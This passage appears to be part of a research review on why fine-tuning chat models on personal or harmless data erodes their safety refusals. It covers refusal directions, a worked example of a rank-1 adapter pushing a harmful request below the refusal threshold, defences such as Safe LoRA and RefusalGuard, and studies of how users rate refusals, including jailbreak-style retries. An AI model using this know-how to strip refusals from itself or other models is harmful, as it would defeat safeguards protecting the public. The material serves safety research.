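Warmth alone is therefore a poor predictor of refusal loss, which seems to depend on whether the friendly replies in the data also go along with whatever the user wants. Cheung and Yang also found increased compliance on a second set of harmful requests, but they measured it with a phrase search, which can miscount a chatty refusal as compliance.

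### From public datasets to one person

The closest thing to a test of personal models uses fictional characters. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 separate copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on data written for one character, such as Po from the film *Kung Fu Panda*. The data mixes general instructions answered in the character's voice with questions about the character's life. The original model refused 98.5% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, while the character models refused 74.8% on average, or about 123 fewer requests.

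Zhao and colleagues then took ten of the characters and trained three models on each, this time changing all the weights. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 95.1% to 73.0% for Llama, from 94.3% to 81.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 98.1% to 91.4% for Gemma-2-9B. Llama's drop was more than three times as large as Gemma's, although both were trained on the same data. The choice of base model may therefore matter as much as anything in the user's data.

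This is closer to personalization than Alpaca is, since each model learned one individual's voice from a narrow set of examples. It still doesn't test real people's harmless data. Zhao and colleagues found that models lost more refusals when the character was more villainous, and a villain's lines aren't clearly harmless. A model that has learned to speak as a villain may also comply because the villain would. Models trained on ordinary users are unlikely to have this problem to the same degree, but they could still learn their owners' willingness to answer requests that the provider wants refused.

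The evidence that training on a real user's harmless data weakens refusals is only indirect. Luo and colleagues' warning about personal data is based on a study by Qi and colleagues, in which none of the datasets came from a single person. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) measures the effect of fitting reward models to individuals and reports a substantial fall in safety scores on two of three datasets. But reward models score replies and don't write them, so these results can't show how often a model trained on one person's data would refuse.

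The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Starting from a model that refuses reliably, a researcher could train 100 adapters, each on one person's history, and another 100 on the same amount of text drawn from all 100 people. Both sets would get the same harmful requests, with several random seeds for each adapter. Comparing the sets would show whether it matters that the data comes from one person. The variation among the single-person adapters would also matter, because a provider with a million users can't rely on the average being acceptable.

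#### Small, narrow and without refusals

Until someone tests whether training on one person's harmless data weakens refusals, the best available approach is to compare such data with the datasets in these experiments and consider whether each difference should increase or reduce the loss of refusals.

One person usually has less data than Alpaca contains, which should help somewhat. Wang and colleagues' 1,000 ordinary examples did little harm. But small datasets aren't always safe, since 100 similar examples undid much of Llama-2's safety training. The number of training passes also matters. OPPU stops after two or three, which could be a bad time to stop because harm in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests was generally highest around the first or second pass.

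Personal data is also narrow. If similarity among training examples does cause refusal loss, this narrowness is the strongest reason to expect personal models to lose more refusals than models trained on the public datasets. But narrow training can also limit the harm a model can do. An adapter trained only on someone's film tags might answer a request for bomb instructions with "thriller", like the models that answered harmful requests with a single letter. The model would have lost a refusal without becoming dangerous. An adapter trained on long emails is more worrying because the model can still write a full answer.

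Personal data contains almost no refusals of the kind a provider wants, since people seldom write "I can't help with that" to their friends. The public datasets also lack them, and Fraser and colleagues deliberately used versions with the safety questions left out, so their results already include the effect of having no refusals in the data. Adding refusals helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5's harmful compliance rate after training was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the original rate of 5.5%.

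#### Whose words the model learns from

Fraser and colleagues' control suggests that the loss of refusals depends heavily on who wrote the training text. A service could build a personal model from the assistant's own past replies, perhaps keeping only those the user liked. These are close to what the model would write without further training, so the loss might be small, as it was when the small Llama trained on its own answers. But selecting replies this way brings in the user's preferences, which could matter if people dislike refusals. The service could instead train on the user's emails and messages, which are full of abbreviations, private jokes and opinions that no assistant would produce. A personal adapter is useful because it learns these. On this evidence, the more an adapter makes a model sound like its user, the greater the risk to refusals. This is my best reading of results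 from one small model on two datasets, and it could easily be wrong for other models or data.

Real personal data won't always be harmless. A year of messages might include a furious argument, a joke about murdering the landlord, or advice on getting hold of someone else's prescription. Most public datasets have had some cleaning, but Llama Guard still flagged 0.6% of Wang and colleagues' ordinary Alpaca examples. In Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' experiment, 5% of unsafe data was enough to eliminate most of a model's refusals. Those examples paired harmful requests with harmful answers, which is worse than anything in most people's messages. Still, evidence from entirely harmless datasets could understate the risk for some users.

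Personal information has a less predictable effect when it stays in the prompt, as in two studies that didn't change any model weights. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gave models a short biography of the user, with or without a mention of a mental health condition. As a result, most models refused harmful tasks more often, and several also refused harmless tasks more often. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) examined the opposite problem, in which stored memories make a harmful request seem reasonable, and found that the effect depends heavily on what the memories are about.

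#### Repeated updates

A personal model needs new training every month or every week to keep up with its owner, but the experiments above mostly train a model once. Five passes through the same data aren't equivalent to repeated updates, because each update brings in new text.

The order of training seems to matter. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a study by Ung and colleagues in which a model lost more safety when it was trained on a task after safety training rather than before. Training on one person's data always comes after safety training, so it happens in the worse order unless the provider repeats the safety training after each update.

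*SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that if one round of training weakens refusals, training on one subject after another must weaken them further, and that existing protective methods deal with only a single round. The argument is plausible, but the losses may not add up. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models partly recovered as training went on, and a tenth month of emails from the same person may contain little that the adapter hasn't already learned. But a new job or a new baby could change someone's writing enough that training on it weakens refusals again.

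*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) requires the model's drift from its original safety to stay below a set tolerance after each round of training. For a personal model, that would mean measuring safety after every update for every user.

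## Why can so small a change to the weights remove refusals?

A model's refusals seem to depend on a small part of its internal workings, so a small change to the weights can weaken them if it affects that part. The evidence for this is fairly good. It is much less clear why training on harmless text would affect that part, and the explanations published in 2026 conflict on what goes wrong.

### Three findings from 2024

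A language model keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, for each token it reads. Each layer in turn changes the list a little. A direction is a pattern in the list that can be strongly or weakly present.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal in open chat models. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later work suggests that a few related directions control refusal, rather than exactly one. Asif and Amiri (2026) follow that work in *RefusalGuard* and describe refusal as a cone, the region of activations that those directions enclose.

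Wei and colleagues studied weights instead of activations in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). Removing a particular 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. They found that safety was also concentrated in a small share of the ranks of the weight matrices. However, cheap fine-tuning could still undo a model's refusals even when the critical weights were mostly protected from change.

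The third finding comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), in which Qi and a different group of colleagues argued that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. A reply tends to continue as it began, whether as a refusal or an answer. Even models with no safety training gave less harmful replies when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal.

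This last finding suggests one way personal data could do damage. Fine-tuning on any text also teaches a model how to begin its responses. A user's emails, for example, might open with "Hi Joan" or go straight to the point. If much of the effect of safety training is on the opening words, learning a new way to open could displace refusals while leaving intact what the model knows about harm. This could also help explain why Fraser and colleagues' small Llama lost so little when trained on its own answers, which already opened the way it normally would.

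### A worked example

A toy example with one matrix and one direction shows how a tiny adapter can be enough to remove a refusal. Let x be the activations that enter a matrix W when the model processes a harmful request, so the output is Wx. Let r be the refusal direction, with length 1. The refusal score r · (Wx) measures how much of the refusal pattern the output contains. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above 2, and this request scores 3.

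A rank-1 adapter adds the matrix baᵀ to W, where a is its input pattern and b its output pattern:

new score = r · (Wx + b(a · x)) = 3 + (r · b)(a · x)

Suppose a · x = 2 and r · b = −0.6. The score then changes by −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, from 3 to 1.8. This is below the threshold of 2, so the model complies.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, this adapter has 0.05% as many weights as W. An OPPU adapter contains 512 such pairs of a and b.

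The same adapter would be hard to notice in daily use. A harmless request that scored 0.5 now scores −0.7, and the model still answers it. A blatantly harmful request that scored 5 now scores 3.8, and the model still refuses it. Only requests near the threshold get a different reply, so a safety test made up of blatantly harmful requests would show no change.

The result depends on the direction of b. If b has length 0.6, r · b equals −0.6 only when b points directly opposite to r. If b is at right angles to r, the score doesn't change, however long b is. If b points in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions, it typically overlaps with r by only about 1/64 of its length. A random b of length 0.6 would therefore move the score by about 0.01, and the model would still refuse.

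Real models have dozens of layers, and later layers can amplify or cancel the effect of earlier ones, so the example proves only that a small change can matter. It doesn't explain why training a model on recipes and meeting minutes would remove refusals. Nobody doing such training is trying to suppress refusals, so one might expect the change to be close to random with respect to r, and harmless.

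### A geometric explanation

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) address the same puzzle in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, but they study changes to all of a model's weights instead of activations. If the model has n weights and refusal depends on d directions among them, about d/n of a random change, measured by squared length, falls in those directions. With ten such directions and 8 billion weights, that is about one part in 800 million, so random changes of any ordinary size would leave refusals intact.

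Unlike a random change to the weights, fine-tuning may push directly against refusal from the first step. This presumably happened when Wang and colleagues trained models to answer requests that the models tended to refuse. Springer and colleagues treat that as the easy case. Their theory is about how training data can damage refusals even when its first push misses the refusal directions.

The theory needs several assumptions. The base model must already refuse exactly as its developers want, though an appendix relaxes this to a weaker condition. Any change in how it answers harmful requests is then a loss, and for a small change Δ in the weights the loss is roughly

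loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's replies change when the weights move in each direction. Springer and colleagues assume that the replies change a lot in a few "steep" directions and very little in the rest. They also assume that the first push of the training, g, lies almost entirely outside the steep directions, but turns partly towards them as the weights move.

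After training for a time t, the change in the weights is

Δ(t) = −tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms

where H describes how the push varies from place to place. The first term misses the steep directions by assumption. Movement along them therefore comes from the second term and grows with t². The loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16. A model could seem safe for a while and then get worse very quickly, with no sudden change in the process underneath.

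The proof has a gap because its formula for the loss is an approximation, and the terms it leaves out can be as large as t³. For short times t³ is larger than t⁴ (at t = 0.1, it is 0.001 compared with 0.0001), so the neglected terms could outweigh the effect that the law describes. A more careful treatment might establish the result, but the published argument doesn't. Springer and colleagues also call the damage "structurally inevitable", which is true only when their conditions hold. The theory depends most on the condition about turning, and they describe the calculation it would need as too computationally demanding to run.

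Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They estimated F from 100 safe replies and found that a few directions dominate. Some of that concentration is due to the small sample, because 100 examples can't produce more than 100 directions out of the 4,096 that the method kept. They also scored how much each fine-tuned model's change overlapped with the steep directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the harmless datasets from the damaging ones, though it failed for the 100 worst Alpaca examples that He and colleagues picked. With adapters, the score had no clear relation to harm, which is a serious weakness if the theory is to explain personal models.

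None of these experiments tracked the loss of refusals over time, so they don't test the fourth-power law. Figures from Asif and Amiri allow a rough comparison. In one of their training runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmful compliance rate started at 7% and had risen by 4 points at checkpoint 100, 10 points at checkpoint 200 and 16 points at checkpoint 400. Under a fourth-power law, a 4-point rise at checkpoint 100 would become a 64-point rise by checkpoint 200. The comparison is only rough because the law concerns the probabilities of replies, not the share that comply, and covers only the start of training. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models also became safer again with more training, so the law can't describe much more than the beginning.

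The theory offers a reason why a first step that looks safe guarantees little. There is almost no evidence yet that it describes how fast refusals disappear. Springer and colleagues' own results contradict even the claim that all fine-tuning makes models more harmful. Their Llama model scored 1.11 on a harm scale from 1 to 5 before training, and 1.10 after they trained an adapter on either school mathematics or conversation summaries.

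### Does the model still recognize harm?

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests mostly intact but breaks the link between recognizing and refusing them, which the paper calls routing. On this view, the model already learned what is harmful from the huge collection of text it was trained on, and safety training only teaches it to refuse the requests it recognizes as harmful.

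Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. They used each layer's output to predict how the model's reply would begin. In the original model, refusal words become more likely through the late layers and overtake the words that begin an answer. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still become more likely, but the words that begin an answer rise earlier and end up more likely than the refusal words.

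Guo and colleagues next copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, but a high figure was close to guaranteed because the final layer's activations determine the next word almost by themselves. Copying earlier layers restored less. This result is more useful, because if the damage had been in the early or middle layers, repairing the activations there should have restored most of the preference.

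Guo and colleagues' other evidence for a late break is that the final layer became 11.2 times "sharper" with respect to refusals, meaning that small weight changes would now alter them more. For a science question task, the increase was only 1.2 times. But they measure sharpness by how strongly training would adjust the weights to produce a refusal. A model that already refuses needs little adjustment, so it scores as flat, and its sharpness rises once it stops refusing. The increase may therefore reflect only the loss of refusals, although that wouldn't explain why the last layer stands out. The measurements also fit poorly with Springer and colleagues' picture of a safety-trained model on steep ground, because extra safety training made most layers about a hundred times flatter.

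Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples returned the harmful compliance rate to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. It would be surprising if ten examples could teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful, so this is good evidence that some of the safety training survived. Starting each reply with "I'm sorry" also cut the rate, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. But Qi and colleagues (2024) had seen a similar effect in models with no safety training, so this result doesn't show that safety training survived in the Llama models. Starting with "I'm sorry" might also make a model refuse harmless requests, which Guo and colleagues don't report testing.

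#### A displaced refusal structure

Asif and Amiri argue that the structure behind refusal itself moves during training. They located the refusal cone in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tracked it. In the run described above, the amount of the refusal pattern in the activations for harmful requests fell to 68% of its original level. The cone also rotated, and one of its directions became dominant. The harmful compliance rate rose from 7% to 41% over the same period. In a separate test, ten harmful examples were enough to cause the same kinds of changes.

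These findings appear to contradict the routing account, but the difference in training data may explain the conflict. Guo and colleagues trained on harmless text, which contains no harmful requests and so probably does little to change how the model represents them. Asif and Amiri's main experiments trained on harmful requests with harmful answers, which directly affects those representations.

That explanation may be right, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Guo and colleagues changed all the weights, while Asif and Amiri trained adapters or small edits to the activations. Asif and Amiri report results for layers 8 to 24 of this model's 32 and find the most damage at layer 16, so they would have missed a change in the last few layers. They also don't name the training data for the run behind their most detailed figures.

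The two accounts are more compatible than they first seem. A refusal pattern at 68% of its original strength is still substantial, but a stronger push towards answering could easily override it. Asif and Amiri also scored whether each reply showed awareness that the request was harmful. With an adapter trained on ten harmful examples, Llama refused only 29.5% of AdvBench requests, yet its awareness score was still 0.89 out of 1. Much of its recognition of harm apparently survived training on harmful data even though refusals collapsed, as expected under the routing account.

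Researchers still disagree about whether the damage to refusals happens in the middle of the network or near the end. A fair test would be to train separate copies of one model on harmless and harmful data, with adapters and with full fine-tuning, and take both sets of measurements on every copy. A method that protects the middle layers won't help much if the damage happens near the end.

### Do adapters do less damage than full fine-tuning?

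The toy example suggests that low rank alone doesn't protect refusals. The best experimental evidence comes from the opposite task, adding refusals. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three models on harmful requests paired with refusals. The models had between 7 and 14 billion weights and had lost much of their safety during reasoning training. Full fine-tuning made them safe but worse at mathematics, science and coding. Low-rank adapters made them about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning ability.

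Rank 1 was sufficient. In the 14-billion-weight model, it gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on a mathematics test and nearly the best on a science test. The change was rank 1 in each of many matrices, so this doesn't mean that a single pattern in the whole model is enough. Full fine-tuning had spread its changes over many more directions, roughly 40 to 100 in most matrices. Training only 16 middle layers was often sufficient too, which fits Asif and Amiri's location for refusal better than Guo and colleagues'.

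Xue and Mirzasoleiman limit their claim to reasoning models, and the advantage of adapters largely disappeared when they gave safety training to an ordinary instruction-following model. They explain the advantage in reasoning models by arguing that safety uses few dimensions and reasoning uses many. In a simplified linear model, they show that the damage to an existing ability grows with the adapter's unneeded rank and shrinks with the number of dimensions the ability uses. With a personal adapter, the existing ability to preserve is refusal, which uses few dimensions, so unneeded rank should damage it more. This extrapolates well beyond what they tested, but if it holds, it is a reason to keep personal adapters small.

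Guo and colleagues compared how much rank-32 adapters and full fine-tuning reduce refusals when trained on harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows how often the models complied with the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues collected in 2023.

| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Adapter, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | Adapter, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
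| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, about 10,000 extra | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 extra | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, about 10,000 extra | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

Adapters did less damage in every row. With 100 examples, the two models as released became slightly safer. With 5,000, adapters removed a large share of Llama's refusals and a smaller share of Qwen's. A small amount of extra safety training brought Llama's starting rate down to 0%, but that model then lost more of its refusals than Llama without the extra training.

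The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of low rank, because full fine-tuning damaged the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, the released Llama fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely better than guessing. With an adapter, it still scored 65.3% after 5,000 examples. The learning rates and batch sizes also differed between the two methods. A fairer comparison would stop training under each method once the models had learned the new task equally well.

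Springer and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. When they trained two models on harmless datasets, adapters left the models less harmful than full fine-tuning did in five of six cases, even though the adapters got three passes through the data and full fine-tuning got only one. Whatever protection adapters give seems to come from changing the model less, but it disappeared with openly harmful data, where adapters made both models more harmful than full fine-tuning did.

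This is moderately good news for personal models, because a rank-8 adapter trained on a short history should do less damage than the full fine-tuning behind some of the most alarming published figures. But a year of someone's messages could easily run to thousands of examples, the range in which Guo and colleagues' Llama adapters failed.

### Constraining or repairing the change

If refusal loss comes from movement along a few directions, blocking or reversing that movement should prevent the loss. Several methods for safer fine-tuning in effect test this idea.

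Safe LoRA (Hsu and colleagues, 2024) corrects an adapter after training. It takes the difference between a safety-trained model and a version without safety training, treats it as the part of the weights that matters for safety, and projects the adapter's change onto it. Hsu and colleagues reported that a model trained on purely malicious data was about as safe after the correction as the original model. CSULoRA, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested on partly unsafe data, also repairs an adapter. SaLoRA (2025) acts earlier, by building into the adapter a fixed filter computed from safety examples. The filter keeps the adapter's output at right angles to the activations associated with safety. In the toy example, this would force r · b to be zero, and the harmful request would still score 3.

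Success with harmful data supports the idea that refusal loss comes from a separable part of the weight change. Personal data might be harder to handle. When someone slips harmful answers into a dataset of school mathematics, the part of the adapter that weakens refusals is largely separate from the part that does the mathematics. In a personal model, the habit of opening every reply as the user would may be both what the user wants and what displaces the refusal, so removing it would also remove some of the personalization.

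RefusalGuard, Asif and Amiri's own method, gives the clearest measure of the cost. It leaves the weights frozen and trains small edits to the activations. It adds a penalty for any part of an edit that falls within the original refusal directions, and edits in all other directions are free. Varying the strength of the penalty on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had a harmful compliance rate of 7% before training, gave these results:

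| Penalty strength | Harmful compliance rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.776 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.749 |

Only the penalty changes from row to row, so this is a fairly direct test of whether movement along the refusal directions causes the loss of refusals. It seems to cause nearly all of it. Restoring most of the refusals lowers task performance by about one point, and restoring the rest lowers it by about two more. In another test, after training on harmless medical questions, a model with an ordinary adapter complied with 33% to 38% of harmful requests and answered 79.2% of the medical questions correctly. With RefusalGuard, the figures were 4% to 5% and 77.5%. The drop in performance was larger after training on ten harmful examples, when Llama scored 67% on school mathematics with RefusalGuard and 76% with an ordinary adapter.

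But some of Asif and Amiri's figures are hard to reconcile. They report that after the harmful training, Llama with RefusalGuard refused 99% of AdvBench requests, but also that 21% of its replies received the highest harm rating or close to it. A refusal shouldn't receive such a rating. Unless the rating reflects the request as well as the reply, one of these figures must be wrong, and the compliance rates in the table deserve some caution for the same reason.

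Springer and colleagues warn that a fixed constraint gives only temporary protection, because training keeps turning towards directions that the constraint doesn't cover. RefusalGuard's constraint is fixed at the start, so its results bear on this warning. With a penalty of 0.1, the refusal directions still drifted about a third as much as without the penalty, and the harmful compliance rate rose from 7% to 12%. This slow loss of protection would have more time to grow in a personal model that gets new training every month.

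Guo and colleagues had less success with a training method that looks for flat solutions, where small weight changes matter little. After 100 harmless examples, it reduced the released Qwen model's harmful compliance rate from 63.6% to 32.7%, but Llama's only from 75.4% to 63.3%. After 5,000 examples, it made almost no difference to Llama, and Qwen did slightly worse with it than without it. If sharpness were the main cause of refusal loss, this method should have done better.

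The easiest repair may be to train the model on a few dozen safety examples after the fine-tuning, as Guo and colleagues did to show that refusals are recoverable. With full fine-tuning, this sometimes lowered scores on general tests, and one Qwen model's score on yes-or-no reading questions fell by 13 points. With adapters, no score on their three general tests fell by as much as one point. They didn't measure whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests. They also had no reason to check whether the repair preserves a person's style, which a provider would need to know before applying it to every personal model.

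## Do users mark refusals down, and what happens when models are trained on their ratings?

The personal models described above learn from text. A provider can also train a model on users' ratings, such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Its refusals then depend partly on how people rate them. On average, people rate refusals badly, although they mind some kinds much less than others. Meta found that a reward model built from its users' reactions sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. But nobody appears to have published how many harmful requests a model fulfils before and after training on real users' ratings.

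### Votes against refusals

Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a free public website for comparing models. Visitors type a request, see replies from two unnamed models side by side, and press one of four buttons: "A is better", "B is better", "tie", or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Because the last two buttons give neither reply a win, the average reply wins fewer than half of its comparisons.

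*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 of these pairs. Pasch trained a small language model on hand-labelled examples to separate ethical refusals, which cite safety or moral concerns, from technical ones, where the responding model lacks the ability or information to answer. According to a summary in *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary replies won 36%.

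Both models in a pair get the same request, which makes the comparison fairer. If a refusal loses, someone preferred another reply to the same request. Still, the 28-point gap probably isn't all due to the refusal. Models refuse risky requests more often, so when one model refuses, the other is also more likely to refuse. A visitor who gets two refusals will probably choose "tie" or "both are bad", neither of which counts as a win.

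Some of these votes were probably against over-refusals, which the provider doesn't want either. The 8% figure doesn't separate those votes from votes against refusals the provider wants.

A reward model trained on such votes would learn to give refusals low scores. Suppose a refusal won 8 of 100 comparisons, lost 56 (a number invented for illustration) and tied the rest. Leaving out the ties, it won one in eight, so its score under the Bradley-Terry formula would be about 1.9 points below that of the competing reply.

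Developers often use language models instead of people as raters, and this seems to favour refusals. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that model judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. He calls this "moderation bias", though a provider that wants those refusals might consider it a useful correction. A provider that replaced model judges with its users' ratings would probably reward refusals less.

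### How the wording changes the rating

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether people mind some refusals less than others. They recruited 480 people in the United States, and each rated eight replies. The requests looked neutral, such as one for classic jokes, and each came with a motive for the participant to act out. In one version the participant was collecting jokes for a coffee-table book, and in the other was looking for jokes to turn against certain groups. The reply was one of five kinds:

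- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that offered something safer
- partial compliance, a vague answer that stayed on the topic but gave no usable details
- a full answer

Participants rated the full answer above all four alternatives, whether their motive was innocent or malicious, and they usually rated the flat refusal lowest. Partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

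The motive had almost no effect on ratings overall, but it did affect reactions to refusals. Participants with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to a correct refusal than participants with an innocent motive did to a mistaken one. If real users behave the same way, they will give the lowest ratings to the refusals that a provider most wants to keep. But the evidence is weak, because the participants were playing a part and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that they stuck to it. The researchers had also screened the full answers for harmful content, so no participant rated dangerous help.

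The kind of reply also strongly predicted how ethically appropriate participants thought it was, even after accounting for the motive. A person who gets used to a compliant assistant might therefore come to see refusals as less appropriate and rate them even lower. This is speculation, since each participant saw each kind of refusal only once.

Partial compliance resembles OpenAI's safe-completions and could be a good compromise between users and providers. But Zheng and colleagues' version contains no phrase such as "I'm sorry, I can't". So if training on ratings moved a model from flat refusals to vague answers, a search for refusal phrases would show a large loss of refusals even though the model was revealing very little.

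Existing reward models rank replies differently from users. Zheng and colleagues had five published reward models and GPT-4o score the same five kinds of reply. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the alternatives to a full answer, and several of the models gave flat refusals the top score when the user's motive was malicious. But two of the reward models scored full answers highest even for requests that looked plainly harmful, whatever the motive. Whether a pooled reward model protects refusals evidently depends on which model the developer picks.

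### Refusals compared with false answers

People can even be more satisfied with a wrong answer than with no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 factual questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with some correct replies and some false ones. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals, worded "I'm unable to answer that question" or something close to it. Some groups also got a brief reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information.

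Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Nahar and colleagues report differences that imply averages of roughly 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for false ones and 1.4 for refusals. Participants also rated the false answers about 0.8 of a point less accurate than the correct ones, so they had some idea which answers were worse. But they didn't know for certain that any answer was false, and might have felt differently if they had.

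Giving a reason for refusing helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18, a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

All of these questions were harmless, and in the refusals the model said it couldn't answer. People might react differently to a model that could help but declines, so the study is only indirectly relevant to safety. It suggests that a reward based on satisfaction would favour almost any confident answer over a refusal, because even false answers scored far higher.

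### Do people leave after a refusal?

Ratings come only from users who choose to give them. Kireyev instead measured whether users sent another message after the model's first reply, using two public collections of real chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal than after an answer. Most of this gap arose because people who make risky requests are less likely to continue however the model responds. After Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked, the difference was only 3 points.

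His method, RAW, compares conversations in which a model refused a request with others in which it fulfilled the same request. Both can happen because a model picks each word partly by chance. For example, two conversations in the logs of Vicuna-13B opened with the same request for a violent gangster's speech. The model refused in one and the user left, while in the other it complied and the user continued. Comparing many such cases is close to running an experiment that assigns refusals at random.

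Let T be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. Let Y(1) be 1 if the user would continue after a refusal, and Y(0) be 1 if the user would continue after an answer. The effect of refusals on the people who got them is then

effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where E means the average. Each conversation reveals only one of the two values, so Kireyev has to estimate the other from similar conversations.

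Vicuna-13B's 537 refusals in the risky conversations produced only 61 closely matched pairs, so the main estimates use every risky conversation and three prediction models. Based on the content of a request, these predict how likely the language model is to refuse, how likely the user is to continue after a refusal, and how likely the user is to continue after an answer. The method takes the difference between the two predictions about the user and corrects it by how far they were from what users actually did. The correction gives more weight to conversations in which the language model's response, whether a refusal or an answer, was less likely.

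Kireyev describes the result as the effect on conversations in which the model refused. But the formula he prints is the standard one for the average effect over all risky conversations, including those in which the model answered. The two numbers can differ if refusals drive away some kinds of users more than others.

He applied the method to 15 models and got 13 estimates precise enough to report as main results. Some of these were for the same model with different groups of users. In seven of the 13, refusals made users less likely to continue. The drop ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-4o, in conversations selected for risky content, to 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 9.8 points for the January 2024 version.

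The other six estimates show no clear effect, but they don't all mean the same thing.

| Model and conversations | Change in users continuing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13B without chat or safety training | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| Koala-13B | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, selected for risk | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
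| GPT-3.5-turbo, selected for risk | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The interval for GPT-4.1-mini nearly rules out a loss of even one point. The interval for GPT-3.5-turbo is so wide that refusals could have caused many users to leave or many to keep talking.

RAW can measure the effect of a refusal only for requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so its results mostly concern borderline requests, where over-refusal is common. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky requests, often so predictably that Kireyev couldn't precisely estimate the effect. Kireyev also warns that people on these research platforms tend to be enthusiasts and testers, and that his figures shouldn't be applied to consumer products.

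Kireyev's results are less alarming than the Arena votes. A user may vote for the other reply nearly every time and still keep talking to the model that refused. Which result matters more depends on what the provider trains on. Rewarding votes would strongly discourage refusals, while rewarding continued conversation might discourage them only slightly, or not at all.

### How much do individuals differ?

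Averages don't show how much users differ in their preference for refusals. Pasch's 8% could mean that every visitor prefers an ethical refusal about one time in twelve, or that 8% of visitors always prefer it and the rest never do. A pooled reward model would score refusals much the same in both cases, but reward models fitted to individual users would not. In the second case, that 8% would train their models to refuse while everyone else trained theirs to comply.

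Some evidence suggests that people react differently to refusals. Refusals by one fixed version of GPT-4o made users 7.6 points less likely to continue in WildChat's general traffic, but only 2.9 points less likely in conversations selected for risky content. Kireyev concludes that the effect depends partly on who the users are. The requests in the two groups also differ, so the gap isn't due only to differences between users.

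The GPT-3.5-turbo users are a clearer example. Of the messages they sent after a refusal, 41% were empty, which made the model try again. Of the rest, 78% repeated the request or pushed it further, and 17.3% used tactics typical of jailbreaks, compared with 4.6% of non-empty messages after the model had complied. These people stayed because they wanted the answer, so it would be a mistake to count their next message as a sign of satisfaction.

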